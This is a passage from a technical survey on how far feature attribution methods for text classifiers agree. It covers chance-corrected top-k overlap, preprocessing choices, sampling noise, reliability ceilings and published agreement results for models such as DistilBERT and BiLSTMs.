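A low score can also be well above chance. On AG News, a set of news texts averaging about 44 words, Krishna and colleagues found rank agreements mostly under 0.1 and counted this as severe disagreement. Chance would produce about 0.02, so two explainers scoring 0.1 would agree on little, but their score would still be about five times the chance level.

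### Correcting for chance

A simple correction puts overlaps from different texts on one scale:

$$\text{corrected overlap} = \frac{\text{overlap} - k/n}{1 - k/n}$$

The result is 0 when the overlap is at the chance level and 1 when the two sets are identical. An overlap of 0.6 with $k = 5$ becomes 0.47 in a text of 20 tokens and −0.07 in a text of 8 tokens. For A and B, the overlap of 1/3 becomes −0.17.

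The formula goes back to 2007 and to feature selection, the task of choosing which variables to give a model. Kuncheva, in *A Stability Index for Feature Selection*, wanted to know whether repeated runs of a selection procedure pick the same features. When she compared randomly ordered lists of ten features, her corrected index stayed around zero for any $k$, while Jaccard similarity rose as $k$ approached ten. The running example has the same problem:

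| $k$ | Overlap of A and B | Chance level | Corrected |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.14 | −0.17 |
| 2 | 0.00 | 0.29 | −0.40 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.43 | −0.17 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.57 | −0.75 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.71 | −0.40 |
| 6 | 0.83 | 0.86 | −0.17 |

The overlap at $k = 6$ alone would give a very different impression of these explainers from the overlap at $k = 2$ alone. The corrected scores are never positive, but they still vary considerably because moving one word in or out of such small sets changes the score a lot.

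The corrected scale is lopsided. If $k$ is at most half of $n$, two sets that share no tokens score $-k/(n-k)$, which is −0.33 for five tokens out of 20 but only −0.05 for five out of 100. A slightly negative score on a long text can therefore mean that the explainers share none of their top tokens. The correction also doesn't make a single comparison less noisy. Random picks would still reach the overlap behind the 0.47 above 7% of the time.

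With a fixed $k$, one should correct each text's overlap for chance before averaging. For example, if $k = 10$ and two texts have 20 and 80 tokens, their chance levels are 0.50 and 0.125, which average 0.31. Using the mean length of 50 tokens would give a chance level of 0.20 and make the explainers look better than they are.

Kuncheva's index requires both sets to be the same size. Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown (2018), in *On the Stability of Feature Selection Algorithms*, extended it to sets of different sizes. For two sets their formula reduces to

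$$1 - \frac{nD}{2\bar k\,(n-\bar k)}$$

where $D$ is the number of tokens in exactly one of the sets and $\bar k$ is the average set size. They also proved that their measure equals Fleiss' kappa, a standard statistic for agreement between raters, when each rater sorts items into two categories. They borrow a rule of thumb for kappa that calls values under 0.40 poor and values over 0.75 excellent. These thresholds are conventions, and nothing about explanations in particular supports them.

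Attribution research has been slow to adopt the correction. Han and Kim (2026), in *Recovery Rates Are Not Comparable Across Transcription Factors*, studied models that read DNA, where researchers check whether the highest-scored stretch of a sequence overlaps the short motif a protein is known to bind. The chance level for 268 proteins ranged from 0.012 to 0.043, depending only on motif length and window size. Han and Kim argue that correcting for chance overturns a published classification of five proteins, but their results support a more modest claim. The correction barely changed the scores of the three high-scoring proteins (0.586 became 0.555, for example) and did not reorder them. It helped with the two lowest scores, 0.013 and 0.009, which could be mistaken for weak successes but are below the chance level of about 0.05. The correction matters much more for text explanations, because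 $k/n$ is often 0.25 or higher.

### Chance compared with what?

The chance level $k/n$ applies when an unrelated explainer is equally likely to pick any token, but real explainers pick some tokens more often than others. Han and Kim found that motifs cluster near the middle of their DNA windows, so an attribution that always favoured the middle would beat uniform chance without using the sequence. Taking position into account raised the chance level for one protein from 0.039 to 0.070.

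The effect can be much larger in text. Suppose a sentence of 20 tokens contains eight content words, and both explainers pick their top five at random from those eight, whatever the model does. Their expected overlap is 5/8, or 0.625, while $k/n$ is 0.25. An observed overlap of 0.6 would then have a corrected score of 0.47, even though it comes only from both explainers favoring content words. A stricter test would shuffle scores separately among content words and among function words, and use the average overlap after shuffling as the chance level.

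In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) compare repeated runs of SHAP, a family of Shapley value estimators, on the same prediction. Two runs of one method ought to be similar, so finding more overlap than between random sets would show little. As a reference, they instead simulate pairs of rankings that are both noisy copies of one hidden ranking. In this simulation, called a Mallows model, the probability of a copy is proportional to $q^m$, where $m$ is the number of feature pairs that the copy orders differently from the hidden ranking. At $q = 0$ every copy is perfect, and as $q$ approaches 1 the copies become random.

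Hwang and colleagues use values of $q$ from 0.3 to 0.5, partly because these match the variation they observed. The reference is therefore useful for comparing settings but is a weak test of whether the variation is large. It also doesn't show how agreement compares with chance, since two runs that disagree more than the simulated copies can still agree far better than unrelated rankings would.

### Choosing k

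The most common choice of $k$ is a fixed number. It is easy to display, and a small one suits readers who look at only a few features, but the chance level then depends on the length of each text. Another option is a fixed share of the length, such as the 10% used in one earlier study, which keeps the chance level close to 0.10. Krishna and colleagues combined the two approaches for news texts by using $k = 11$, a quarter of the average length, for every text.

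Any single $k$ is somewhat arbitrary, so it helps to report several. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) reports overlap for the top 5%, 10%, 20% and 25% of features. Chance alone would produce those same percentages of overlap on average, so readers need to correct a rising overlap for chance before using it to judge where in the ranking the attributions agree.

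A fixed $k$ can also cut in the wrong place. A sentence may have two words with high scores or eight. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2023), in *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods*, proposed letting each attribution determine its own $k$. Their algorithm goes through the scores in text order and selects a token if its score is

- higher than the scores of both neighbouring tokens, and
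- higher than the average score in the text.

For that explainer and sentence, $k$ is the number of selected tokens. The first condition prevents neighbouring high-scoring words from all being selected.

Kamp and colleagues tested this on e-SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Human annotators had highlighted the words that justified each label, about four per pair. The researchers fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small transformer, to an F1 score of 0.89. They used six explainers: the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients, a version of each multiplied by the input, LIME, and Partition SHAP, which estimates Shapley values for groups of tokens.

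Their measure, agreement@k, scores each token by the share of explainers that selected it, then averages these scores over all tokens that at least one explainer selected. For two explainers it equals $(1+J)/2$, where $J$ is the Jaccard index, so it can't fall below 0.5 even if they share no tokens. If each explainer selects four tokens from an input of 21, the average length, two unrelated attributions would score about 0.56.

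Dynamic $k$ raised agreement for two explainers in particular, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients. For gradient times input, the summed agreement with the other methods rose by 0.10 compared with $k = 1$, 0.05 compared with $k = 3$ and 0.01 compared with $k = 5$. For Integrated Gradients, the gains were at most 0.04. Neither explainer gained anything compared with values of $k$ above 5.

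Some of this improvement probably comes from chance, because the algorithm selected more than one token on average: 7.3 for Integrated Gradients and 4.5 for Partition SHAP. For unrelated attributions over 21 tokens, increasing $k$ from 1 to 7 would by itself raise agreement@k from 0.52 to 0.60.

Kamp and colleagues also note that the dynamic values are close to four, the number of words that people highlight, and suggest using them where no human annotations exist. But random scores would produce similar values. If the scores are independent and symmetric around their average, a token with two neighbours meets both conditions with probability 7/24, so an input of 21 tokens would have between five and six peaks on average. A realistic number of peaks is therefore not evidence that an explainer has found the words that matter.

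The running example shows how much the rule can change a comparison. B's scores have one peak above the average, at "thin". A's scores also peak at "thin", but A's highest score is at "moving", the last word. If a peak must have a neighbour on each side, "moving" doesn't qualify, so both explainers select only "thin" and agree perfectly, despite a correlation of −0.50. If the last word can count as a peak, A selects both words while B selects only "thin". The formula for sets of different sizes then gives 0.58, compared with −0.17 at $k = 3$. With sets this small, though, B's one word would be among A's two by chance in 29% of cases.

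Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2024) acknowledge in their follow-up, *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement*, that the original algorithm needed testing against baselines and does not explicitly handle negative scores. They report that a version with an adjusted threshold passes their baseline tests. They also argue that without the neighbour condition, whole groups of adjacent tokens would enter the sets, increasing $k$ and raising agreement unnecessarily.

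### What the cut-off discards

Top-k overlap ignores the sizes of the scores. If one explainer puts 90% of its total score on one word and another spreads its total evenly over five, they can still have the same top five words and an overlap of 1. Only the first explanation would lead a reader to conclude that the model relied on a single word.

Top-k overlap also turns small differences at the cut-off into large ones. A scores "thin" 5 and "but" 4. If these scores were swapped, "thin" would drop out of A's top three and the overlap with B would fall from 1/3 to 0, while Spearman's coefficient would only move from −0.50 to −0.64. Hwang and colleagues found a similar contrast in a credit-scoring dataset. For one neural network, the top three features of repeated SHAP runs differed by more than the study's reference level in 49% of comparisons, while the overall distance between the score vectors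 almost never did. They link this to features with close scores. But near-ties around third place can't fully explain it, because the most important feature also differed between runs in 43% of comparisons.

Top-k overlap is also unaffected by how words are ranked below the cut-off. If two explainers share their top three words but rank all the others in opposite orders, their overlap at $k = 3$ is still 1. This is harmless when only a few words affect the output, but misleading when the model's decision depends on many weak cues.

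Finally, top-k overlap gives no credit for near misses. In one sentence from Kamp and colleagues' follow-up, the tokenizer splits "unloading" into "un" and "##loading". If two explainers each select a different half, the measure counts no agreement, even though both selected part of the same word. Kamp and colleagues therefore also compared explainers on phrases, counting a phrase as selected if it contains a selected token, and found higher agreement. However, their inputs average 24.4 tokens but only 15.3 phrases. If four selected tokens fall in four different phrases, the chance level rises from 0.16 to 0.26, so some of the extra agreement would appear even between unrelated attributions.

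## Which choices made before scoring change the result?

Before computing an agreement score, researchers have to reduce each explainer's output to one number per token, then decide which tokens to count and how to combine results across sentences. In small examples, most of these choices can turn a positive correlation into a negative one, and some also have large effects on scores from real models. Random variation also lowers the score, because an explainer whose output varies from run to run can't agree closely with another.

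### Signs and magnitudes

Suppose explainer C gives the words "thin", "but", "deeply" and "moving" the signed scores −6, −1, 4 and 5, while explainer D returns only the magnitudes 6, 1, 4 and 5. The Pearson correlation between the two sets of scores is −0.12, although they differ only in sign. Taking the absolute values of C's scores raises the correlation to 1.

Taking absolute values can also hide a disagreement. If D returned 6, 1, −4 and −5, reversing the direction of every effect, the signed correlation would be −1, but the absolute values would match perfectly. If one explainer returns only magnitudes, the comparison has to use magnitudes for both.

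### Reducing a gradient to one number

A gradient has one entry for every number in a token's embedding, often several hundred. Researchers usually reduce these entries to their sum, their mean, or their L2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of squares. The sum and the mean always rank tokens identically, because all the embeddings have the same length. The norm can produce the opposite ranking, because positive and negative entries cancel in a sum but not in a norm:

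| Token | Entries | Sum | L2 norm |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| thin | 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 1.7 |
| deeply | 2, −1, 1 | 2 | 2.4 |
| moving | 3, −3, 1 | 1 | 4.4 |

In *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, Zaman and Belinkov (2022) measured this effect on multilingual models that classify how two sentences are logically related. They computed attributions for English inputs and their translations into four languages, matched the words, and averaged the Spearman correlations. For gradient times input, the average was 0.06 with the mean and 0.72 with the L2 norm. For Integrated Gradients, the averages were 0.19 and 0.61. Choosing the mean or the L2 norm hardly mattered for the plain gradient (0.57 either way), because their version takes absolute values first, so positive and negative values can't cancel.

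Zaman and Belinkov interpret a higher correlation between attributions for translations as greater faithfulness, since a faithful explainer should treat translations alike. But one of their methods uses only a layer's activations, so its scores don't depend on which output it is meant to explain. With the L2 norm, it still reached a correlation of 0.70. Attributions can therefore agree across translations because of properties of the words that have little to do with the prediction.

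The reductions also measure different things. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) distinguishes a word's sensitivity, how strongly the output reacts to changes in it, from its saliency, its marginal effect on the prediction. Gradients measure sensitivity, while gradient times input measures saliency. The word "gradients" alone doesn't identify the method a paper used, since *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) counts six variants of the plain gradient, from three reductions and two choices of output score. Even the formula for one reduction can vary. *Distilling neural networks into skipgram-level decision lists* (2020) writes the L2 norm without the square root, which can change Pearson correlations.

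### Merging word pieces

Comparing a token-level explainer with a word-level one requires merging the scores of word pieces. Suppose a tokenizer splits "deeply" into "deep" and "##ly", and the token-level explainer scores these pieces 5 and 2, "thin" 4 and "moving" 6. The word-level explainer scores "thin" 1, "moving" 2 and "deeply" 3. Their agreement depends on the merging rule:

| Rule | thin | deeply | moving | Spearman |
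|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Sum | 4 | 7 | 6 | 1.00 |
| Maximum | 4 | 5 | 6 | 0.50 |
| Mean | 4 | 3.5 | 6 | −0.50 |

Summing token scores into word scores suits explainers whose scores add up to the change in the output, because the total stays the same. *Explaining News Bias Detection* (2025) sums SHAP values for this reason. However, summing positive scores favours words with many tokens. *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models* (Bogaert, de Marneffe and colleagues, 2024) uses an average instead. The choice doesn't always matter. *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?* (2024) merges token scores into scores for whole examples in a prompt, and the overall trend was the same with the sum and the maximum.

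Merging fine-grained scores into word scores doesn't necessarily remove noise. In *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification* (2025), agreement on word-based tasks was no higher than 0.6 after merging. Perturbing whole words from the start was much more reliable.

Scoring larger units, such as phrases or sentences, makes high agreement more likely by chance. *More Than Words* (2021) compares SHAP attributions from two BERT classifiers that differ only in their initial weights. In 53% of film reviews, the top quarter of sentences was identical for both. But two unrelated attributions would pick the same top two of eight sentences once in 28 times, whereas they would almost never pick the same top 50 of 200 tokens.

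### Special tokens and punctuation

A token that both explainers score as unimportant also raises the correlation, though less than the begin token does in the running example. If that sentence ended with a full stop that A and B both scored 0, Pearson and Spearman would both rise from −0.50 to 0. Then adding an end marker that both also scored 0 would raise Pearson further, to 0.21. This agreement is real, but it shows only that both explainers score these tokens as unimportant.

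Dropping punctuation can hide a real difference between explanations. Bogaert and colleagues present explanations of one news article from three copies of a classifier trained with different random seeds. Two copies emphasised punctuation, conjunctions and the first words of clauses, while the third emphasised nouns for political actors, such as "gouvernement". Removing punctuation before scoring would remove part of this contrast. Reporting the score both with and without punctuation is safer than choosing whichever version looks better.

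### Averaging sentences or pooling tokens

With many sentences, one can compute a correlation for each and average them, or pool all the tokens and compute a single correlation. The results can have opposite signs:

| Case | Sentence | Explainer A | Explainer B | Correlation | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Agreement created | 1 | 1, 2, 3 | 3, 2, 1 | −1 | 0.95 |
| | 2 | 11, 12, 13 | 13, 12, 11 | −1 | |
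| Agreement hidden | 1 | 1, 2, 3 | 11, 12, 13 | 1 | −0.95 |
| | 2 | 11, 12, 13 | 1, 2, 3 | 1 | |

Pooling tokens from different sentences mixes agreement about tokens within a sentence with differences in average score between sentences, which are common. If Integrated Gradients scores and Shapley values each sum to an output change of 1, the average score is 0.2 in a five-token sentence and 0.02 in a 50-token sentence. Pooling short and long sentences can therefore produce a positive correlation between the two methods from length alone.

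Averaging the correlations, as Zaman and Belinkov do, avoids this. But it gives a five-token sentence as much weight as a 50-token one, though the shorter sentence's correlation is much noisier. Another solution is to standardise the scores within each sentence, by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, and then pool them. The pooled Pearson correlation is then the average of the sentence correlations, weighted by length.

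### Noise from sampling

LIME and Kernel SHAP rely on random samples, so their scores change from run to run unless the user fixes the random seed. In *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification*, Yang, Yin and colleagues (2023) explained a BERT classifier's predictions for 500 Yelp reviews using five seeds. The average Spearman correlation between two runs of Kernel SHAP was 0.16 with 200 samples per review, 0.37 with 2,000 and 0.63 with 8,000. At 200 samples, two runs shared only about one of their top five tokens. Runs agreed less on longer texts.

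Shapley Value Sampling, which adds tokens one at a time in random orders, reached a rank correlation of 0.84 between runs with 25 orders, but it took about three minutes per review, while Kernel SHAP took two with 8,000 samples. A low mean squared error between runs can be misleading. With only 25 samples, Kernel SHAP's error rounded to 0.00, but its rank correlation was 0.04.

### The reliability ceiling

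This noise limits how well two explainers can be expected to agree. Suppose each attribution consists of a stable part plus a random error, so that $a = s + e$ and $b = t + e'$. Assume that the errors are independent of the stable parts, of each other, and from run to run. Explainer A's self-agreement is the correlation between two of its runs on the same input. Only the stable part is common to both runs, so

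$$r_{aa} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(s)}{\mathrm{Var}(s)+\mathrm{Var}(e)}$$

and similarly for B. The errors add nothing to the covariance between $a$ and $b$, but they increase both variances. The expected correlation is therefore

$$r_{ab} = r_{st}\,\sqrt{r_{aa}\,r_{bb}}$$

The correlation between the stable parts, $r_{st}$, can't exceed 1, so the observed correlation can't exceed $\sqrt{r_{aa}\,r_{bb}}$, the reliability ceiling. With self-agreements of 0.7 and 0.8, the ceiling is $\sqrt{0.56}$, or about 0.75. An observed correlation of 0.50 then corresponds to a correlation of about 0.50/0.75 = 0.67 between the stable parts.

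Integrated Gradients involves no sampling, so its self-agreement on a fixed model is 1. Based on Yang and colleagues' figures, the ceiling on its correlation with Kernel SHAP would be about 0.40 when Kernel SHAP uses 200 samples and 0.79 when it uses 8,000. An observed correlation of 0.35 would be close to the maximum at 200 samples but less than half of it at 8,000. These ceilings are approximate because the formula applies to Pearson correlations, and Yang and colleagues report Spearman correlations.

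The assumption of independent errors fails if two explainers use the same random masks. An unlucky sample of masks then distorts both attributions in similar ways, and their correlation can exceed the supposed ceiling. A correlation from one short sentence can also exceed it by chance. Dividing the observed correlation by a ceiling of 0.40 to correct it also multiplies any error in it by 2.5.

It is therefore better to reduce the noise first, by using more samples or averaging several runs. Averaging $m$ runs raises a self-agreement of $r$ to $mr/(1+(m-1)r)$, so averaging four runs raises it from 0.7 to 0.90.

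High self-agreement doesn't show that an explainer is accurate. SHAP fills in missing features with values from background data, and Hwang and colleagues tested a version that summarises these data by cluster centres. Its explanations varied much less between runs. But on a large credit dataset, 78% to 90% of them differed from the full-background explanation in their top three features by more than the study's reference level. Summarising the data had changed the value function, which a correction for random error can't detect.

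### Retrained copies of a model

Attributions can also change when someone retrains the model, even if the explainer is deterministic. Bogaert and colleagues fine-tuned CamemBERT, a French language model, 200 times to distinguish news from opinion articles, changing only the random seed. Accuracy ranged from 93.1% to 96.6%. For two short news texts, the Pearson correlations between explanations from different copies were 0.15 and 0.39. The correlations were nearly the same, 0.13 and 0.38, among the 100 copies with the closest accuracy, so differences in accuracy don't explain the variation.

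Two texts provide weak support for a general estimate. *On Explaining Your Explanations of BERT* (2021) reports that changing the initial weights had a limited effect, though the effect was larger on long sentences.

The choice of task also affects agreement scores. In *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026) trained models to tell sentences containing "John" from sentences containing "James". The explanations were almost identical across models. When the second class was instead marked only by the absence of "John", its sentences had no decisive word to highlight, and the correlation for that class fell to around 0.7.

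That 0.7 is not directly comparable with Bogaert and colleagues' figures, because Loncour and colleagues correlate each explanation with the mean of the others. If every pair of explanations correlates at $r$ and all have the same spread, the correlation of one with the mean of $m$ others is

$$\frac{r}{\sqrt{\big(1+(m-1)r\big)/m}}$$

which approaches $\sqrt{r}$ as $m$ grows. A correlation of 0.7 with the mean therefore corresponds to about 0.49 between two individual explanations.

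Many models can perform equally well on a task but solve it differently, which is called the Rashomon effect. In *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning*, Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2023) trained 20 news classifiers and 100 models on each of three tabular datasets, varying only the initial weights, and kept those within 5% of the best accuracy. The same explainer often gave very different attributions for the same prediction by two of these models. The measured difference depended on the explainer, the dataset and the measure.

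Müller and colleagues also ranked the ten pairs of five explainers by how closely they agreed, separately for each model. Between models, these rankings had an average Kendall's tau of 0.57 to 0.95, depending on the dataset and measure. For top-k overlap on the news classifiers, it was 0.67. So a finding that LIME agrees better with Kernel SHAP than with Integrated Gradients may not hold for an equally accurate copy of the model. The averages probably overstate how stable the rankings are, because they include only taus with a p-value below 0.05. With ten items and no ties, that excludes every tau between −0.51 and 0.51.

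The reliability ceiling should account for variation between retrained copies only when the attributions come from different models. When two explainers are applied to the same model, that model's peculiarities are part of what they should agree on.

### References from other documents and untrained models

The chance level from shuffling tokens ignores patterns that occur in every text. A different-document reference accounts for them by comparing one explainer's attribution of a text with the other's attribution of an unrelated text. Suppose B explains another seven-word sentence and gives the begin token a score of 40 and the words scores of 1 to 7, in an order unrelated to A's. The Pearson correlation between these scores and A's original attribution would average 0.98. So the 0.96 between A and B in the running example is no evidence that they agree about that sentence.

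Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026) report such a reference in *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*, an October 2026 study of 67 models and 850 documents. They measured how much attention each token receives across a whole model, removed the average effect of position, and computed a Spearman correlation for each document:

| Comparison | Same document | Different document | Retrained copies, same document |
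|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One model with the consensus of the others | 0.867 | 0.015 | 0.942 |
| Two models | 0.761 | 0.014 | 0.900 |

The last column, which serves as a practical ceiling, comes from ten copies of Pythia-410M that differ only in their pretraining seed. The figures in the top row are higher mostly because of averaging. The formula above predicts 0.87 from 0.761 with 66 other models, and 0.94 from 0.900 with nine other copies. Deleting punctuation and whitespace raised the 0.867 to 0.873, so the agreement doesn't depend on them.

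The near-zero reference shows that the agreement is specific to each document, but not that it depends on what the document means. If all models simply gave more weight to rare words, their scores would still agree only when they scored the same document. In a related test on models that share a tokenizer, agreement was 0.83 on real text, 0.72 on shuffled words and still 0.60 on random tokens. The scrambled texts also differed in length, so the exact gaps are uncertain.

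An untrained model provides another point of comparison. *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers* (Zafar, Donini and colleagues, 2021) compared a trained classifier with a retrained copy and with a version with its final layers reset to random weights. The table gives the average Jaccard similarity of the top 25% of tokens, for which the chance level is about 0.14. SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the input.

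| Explainer | Two trained copies | Trained and reset |
|---|---:|---:|
| Plain gradient | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.65 | 0.29 |

The plain gradient's overlap of 0.68 is far above chance but no higher than its overlap with the reset model. Most of it must therefore come from something other than what the final layers learned, such as the words themselves or the rest of the network, which Zafar and colleagues left unchanged. Only Kernel SHAP's overlap fell substantially when they reset those layers.

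## How much do explanation methods agree in practice?

Explainers that share most of their computation usually agree moderately or strongly. Other pairs often agree only slightly better than chance, especially on transformers. The most detailed measurements were made in 2022 on models far smaller than current ones. Studies from 2025 and 2026 cover larger models that generate text, but most of them measure something slightly different from agreement between two explainers on the same output.

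### Correlations on a transformer and a recurrent network

Jain and Wallace found that attention correlated weakly with two simple explainers in recurrent networks. Neely and colleagues tested whether this held for newer explainers and for a transformer, first in a 2021 workshop paper and then in a fuller 2022 version. They trained DistilBERT and a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads text in both directions, three times each on each of five datasets. For each trained model, they explained 500 random test examples and averaged Kendall's tau over them.

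In two of the datasets, the model judges the sentiment of one text. SST-2 has single sentences from film reviews, and IMDb has whole reviews of up to 240 tokens. The other three datasets have pairs of texts. In MNLI and SNLI, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, and in Quora it decides whether two questions are duplicates.

Besides LIME and Integrated Gradients, the comparison included DeepLIFT, which scores tokens by how the network's activations differ from those on a reference input. It also included two estimators of Shapley values. Grad-SHAP builds on Integrated Gradients, and Deep-SHAP builds on DeepLIFT. Neely and colleagues used attention rollout on DistilBERT and raw attention weights on the BiLSTM. The table gives the mean tau for some pairs of methods on two datasets.

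| Pair | DistilBERT, SST-2 | DistilBERT, SNLI | BiLSTM, SST-2 | BiLSTM, SNLI |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Integrated Gradients and Grad-SHAP | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.97 | 0.65 |
| DeepLIFT and Deep-SHAP | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.87 | 0.58 |
| Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.81 | 0.22 |
| Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| LIME and Integrated Gradients | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
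| LIME and DeepLIFT | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.47 | 0.17 |
| Attention and Integrated Gradients | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.26 |

On DistilBERT, only two pairs of explainers agree even moderately. Across the five datasets, Integrated Gradients and Grad-SHAP score 0.39 to 0.55, and DeepLIFT and Deep-SHAP score 0.45 to 0.60. In both pairs, one explainer builds on the other. Every other pair averages between 0.00 and 0.29.

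Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP have a mean tau of only 0.04 to 0.18 on DistilBERT, which is surprising because both are meant to estimate Shapley values. Neely and colleagues also tried attention flow, an attention-based method that earlier theoretical work had linked to Shapley values. Its mean tau was 0.02 to 0.12 with Grad-SHAP and 0.12 to 0.23 with Deep-SHAP. Methods linked to the same theory therefore agreed much less than methods that shared a calculation.

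The results for the BiLSTM on SST-2 are very different. All six pairs among Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP have a mean tau above 0.8. LIME's agreement with these four is lower, at 0.44 to 0.50.

Agreement varies a lot around these averages from sentence to sentence. For Integrated Gradients and Grad-SHAP on DistilBERT and SST-2, tau has a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.24, so the two methods can agree closely on one sentence and hardly at all on another. For Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP, the standard deviation is 0.19, close to the value of about 0.17 expected for unrelated attributions of a 19-token sentence. On a typical sentence, the agreement between these two methods is therefore hard to distinguish from that between unrelated ones.

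### Is attention the odd one out?

The next table averages the published figures to compare attention with the other explainers. "Explainers" is the average of the ten pairs among LIME, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP, and "attention" is the average of attention's five pairs with them.

| Dataset | DistilBERT, explainers | DistilBERT, attention | BiLSTM, explainers | BiLSTM, attention |
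|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| IMDb | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.71 | 0.22 |
| SST-2 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.71 | 0.13 |
| MNLI | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.24 |
| Quora | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.32 | 0.05 |
| SNLI | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

On the sentiment tasks, the BiLSTM's attention correlates clearly less with the explainers than they do with each other, which fits what Jain and Wallace found. On DistilBERT, low correlation is no reason to single out attention. The explainers' averages there depend heavily on two closely related pairs. The other eight pairs average only 0.06 to 0.18, and attention rollout's average correlation with the explainers is at least slightly higher than that on every dataset.

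The BiLSTM's attention weights might also disagree with other explanation methods because the learned weights contribute little to accuracy on these tasks. When Neely and colleagues replaced them with uniform weights, test accuracy changed by less than one percentage point on every dataset, so there is little reason to expect the learned weights to track importance closely. Neely and colleagues caution, however, that a network trained with uniform weights may solve the task in a different way.

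### Effects of task and input length

Agreement on the BiLSTM depends strongly on the task. The explainers' average agreement is 0.71 on both sentiment datasets but only 0.30 to 0.44 on the three datasets with pairs of texts. Accuracy doesn't explain the difference, since the model is 83% accurate on both SST-2, a sentiment dataset, and Quora, a pair dataset. DistilBERT's agreement doesn't drop on the pair datasets, and its highest average is on one of them, MNLI. But its agreement is so low on every dataset that it couldn't drop much.

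SST-2 and IMDb both involve the sentiment of film reviews, but the IMDb texts are much longer, so comparing the two is useful for looking at length. On the BiLSTM, the overall average is 0.71 for both datasets because two changes offset each other. From SST-2 to IMDb, average agreement among the four explainers other than LIME falls from 0.87 to 0.78, while LIME's average agreement with them rises from 0.48 to 0.61. On DistilBERT, LIME's average agreement with the same four falls from 0.16 to 0.08.

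Sampling noise could explain part of the drop in agreement on DistilBERT. LIME used 1,000 samples for every text, and Yang and colleagues found that repeated runs of Kernel SHAP, a similar method, agree less on longer texts. But the same noise should also have lowered LIME's agreement on the BiLSTM, and that agreement rose. These results don't support a general rule that explainers agree less on long inputs.

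### Heatmaps that look alike

Explanations can look similar even when their tau is low. Neely and colleagues show heatmaps of one SST-2 sentence in which every explainer except Integrated Gradients highlights the word "technically", and most of the other highlighted words are roughly the same too. Yet the mean tau across all pairs of explainers for this sentence is 0.01.

Tau can be low even when two methods agree on the most important words. If two attributions of a 19-token sentence rank the same word first and are otherwise unrelated, that word contributes 18 concordant pairs out of 171, so the expected tau is only 0.11. If they share the top two words in the same order, the expected tau rises to 0.20. A reader who looks only at the brightest words in a heatmap would see strong agreement in both cases.

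A second example, from MNLI, has a mean tau of 0.05, slightly higher than the first, but the explainers highlight visibly different words. Full-list correlations this close to zero can't show whether explainers share a few top words or none.

### Disagreement in data scientists' work

Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at three American technology and finance companies. Twenty-one (84%) had often encountered disagreements between explainers, and 24 (96%) thought that the raw values were not directly comparable.

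One interviewee had seen one explanation in which a bankruptcy contributed towards a loan denial and another in which it contributed against the denial. The 84% is probably not representative of data scientists in general, because Krishna and colleagues recruited through the companies' explainable machine learning groups and related mailing lists.

They then measured agreement between six explainers: LIME, Kernel SHAP, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients. They used two tables of personal records, a set of news texts and a set of photographs, with six kinds of models, from logistic regression to an image network.

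On COMPAS, the reoffending dataset with seven features, the plain gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients, whatever the measure or model. Explainers from different pairs consistently agreed less, although all four use gradients. For the neural network, 14 of the 15 pairs of explainers had a negative rank correlation on more than one defendant.

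Rank agreement was lower on German Credit, which has 20 features, than on COMPAS, which has 7. Krishna and colleagues suggest that this is because more features allow more possible rankings. Chance alone would lower rank agreement, since the level expected by chance is 1/7 on COMPAS and 1/20 on German Credit. They also found that agreement between explainers on the neural network was similar to or lower than agreement on logistic regression, which suggests that disagreement may grow with model complexity.

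The news classifier was an LSTM, a recurrent network like the one in the previous study. LIME's average Spearman correlation with the other explainers was 0.273, and Kernel SHAP's was 0.113. Some of this gap may be noise, since both methods used 500 samples per text. Krishna and colleagues report that the attributions did not change significantly with more samples. Yang and colleagues, however, found Kernel SHAP far from stable even with 2,000 samples, though they used a different model and longer texts.

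LIME's 0.273 is much lower than its agreement on the BiLSTM's sentiment tasks, where its mean tau with the other explainers, excluding attention, was at least 0.44. Tau is usually the smaller of the two coefficients, so the real gap is even wider. The studies differ in their tasks and explainers, so the cause is uncertain, but using a recurrent network doesn't guarantee high agreement.

On the news texts, the plain gradient and gradient times input had the highest overlap mentioned, sharing 61% of their top 11 words. Chance would give about 25%, so the overlap corrected for chance is 0.48. This pair was among those that consistently disagreed on COMPAS, so a ranking of pairs from one type of data may not hold for another.

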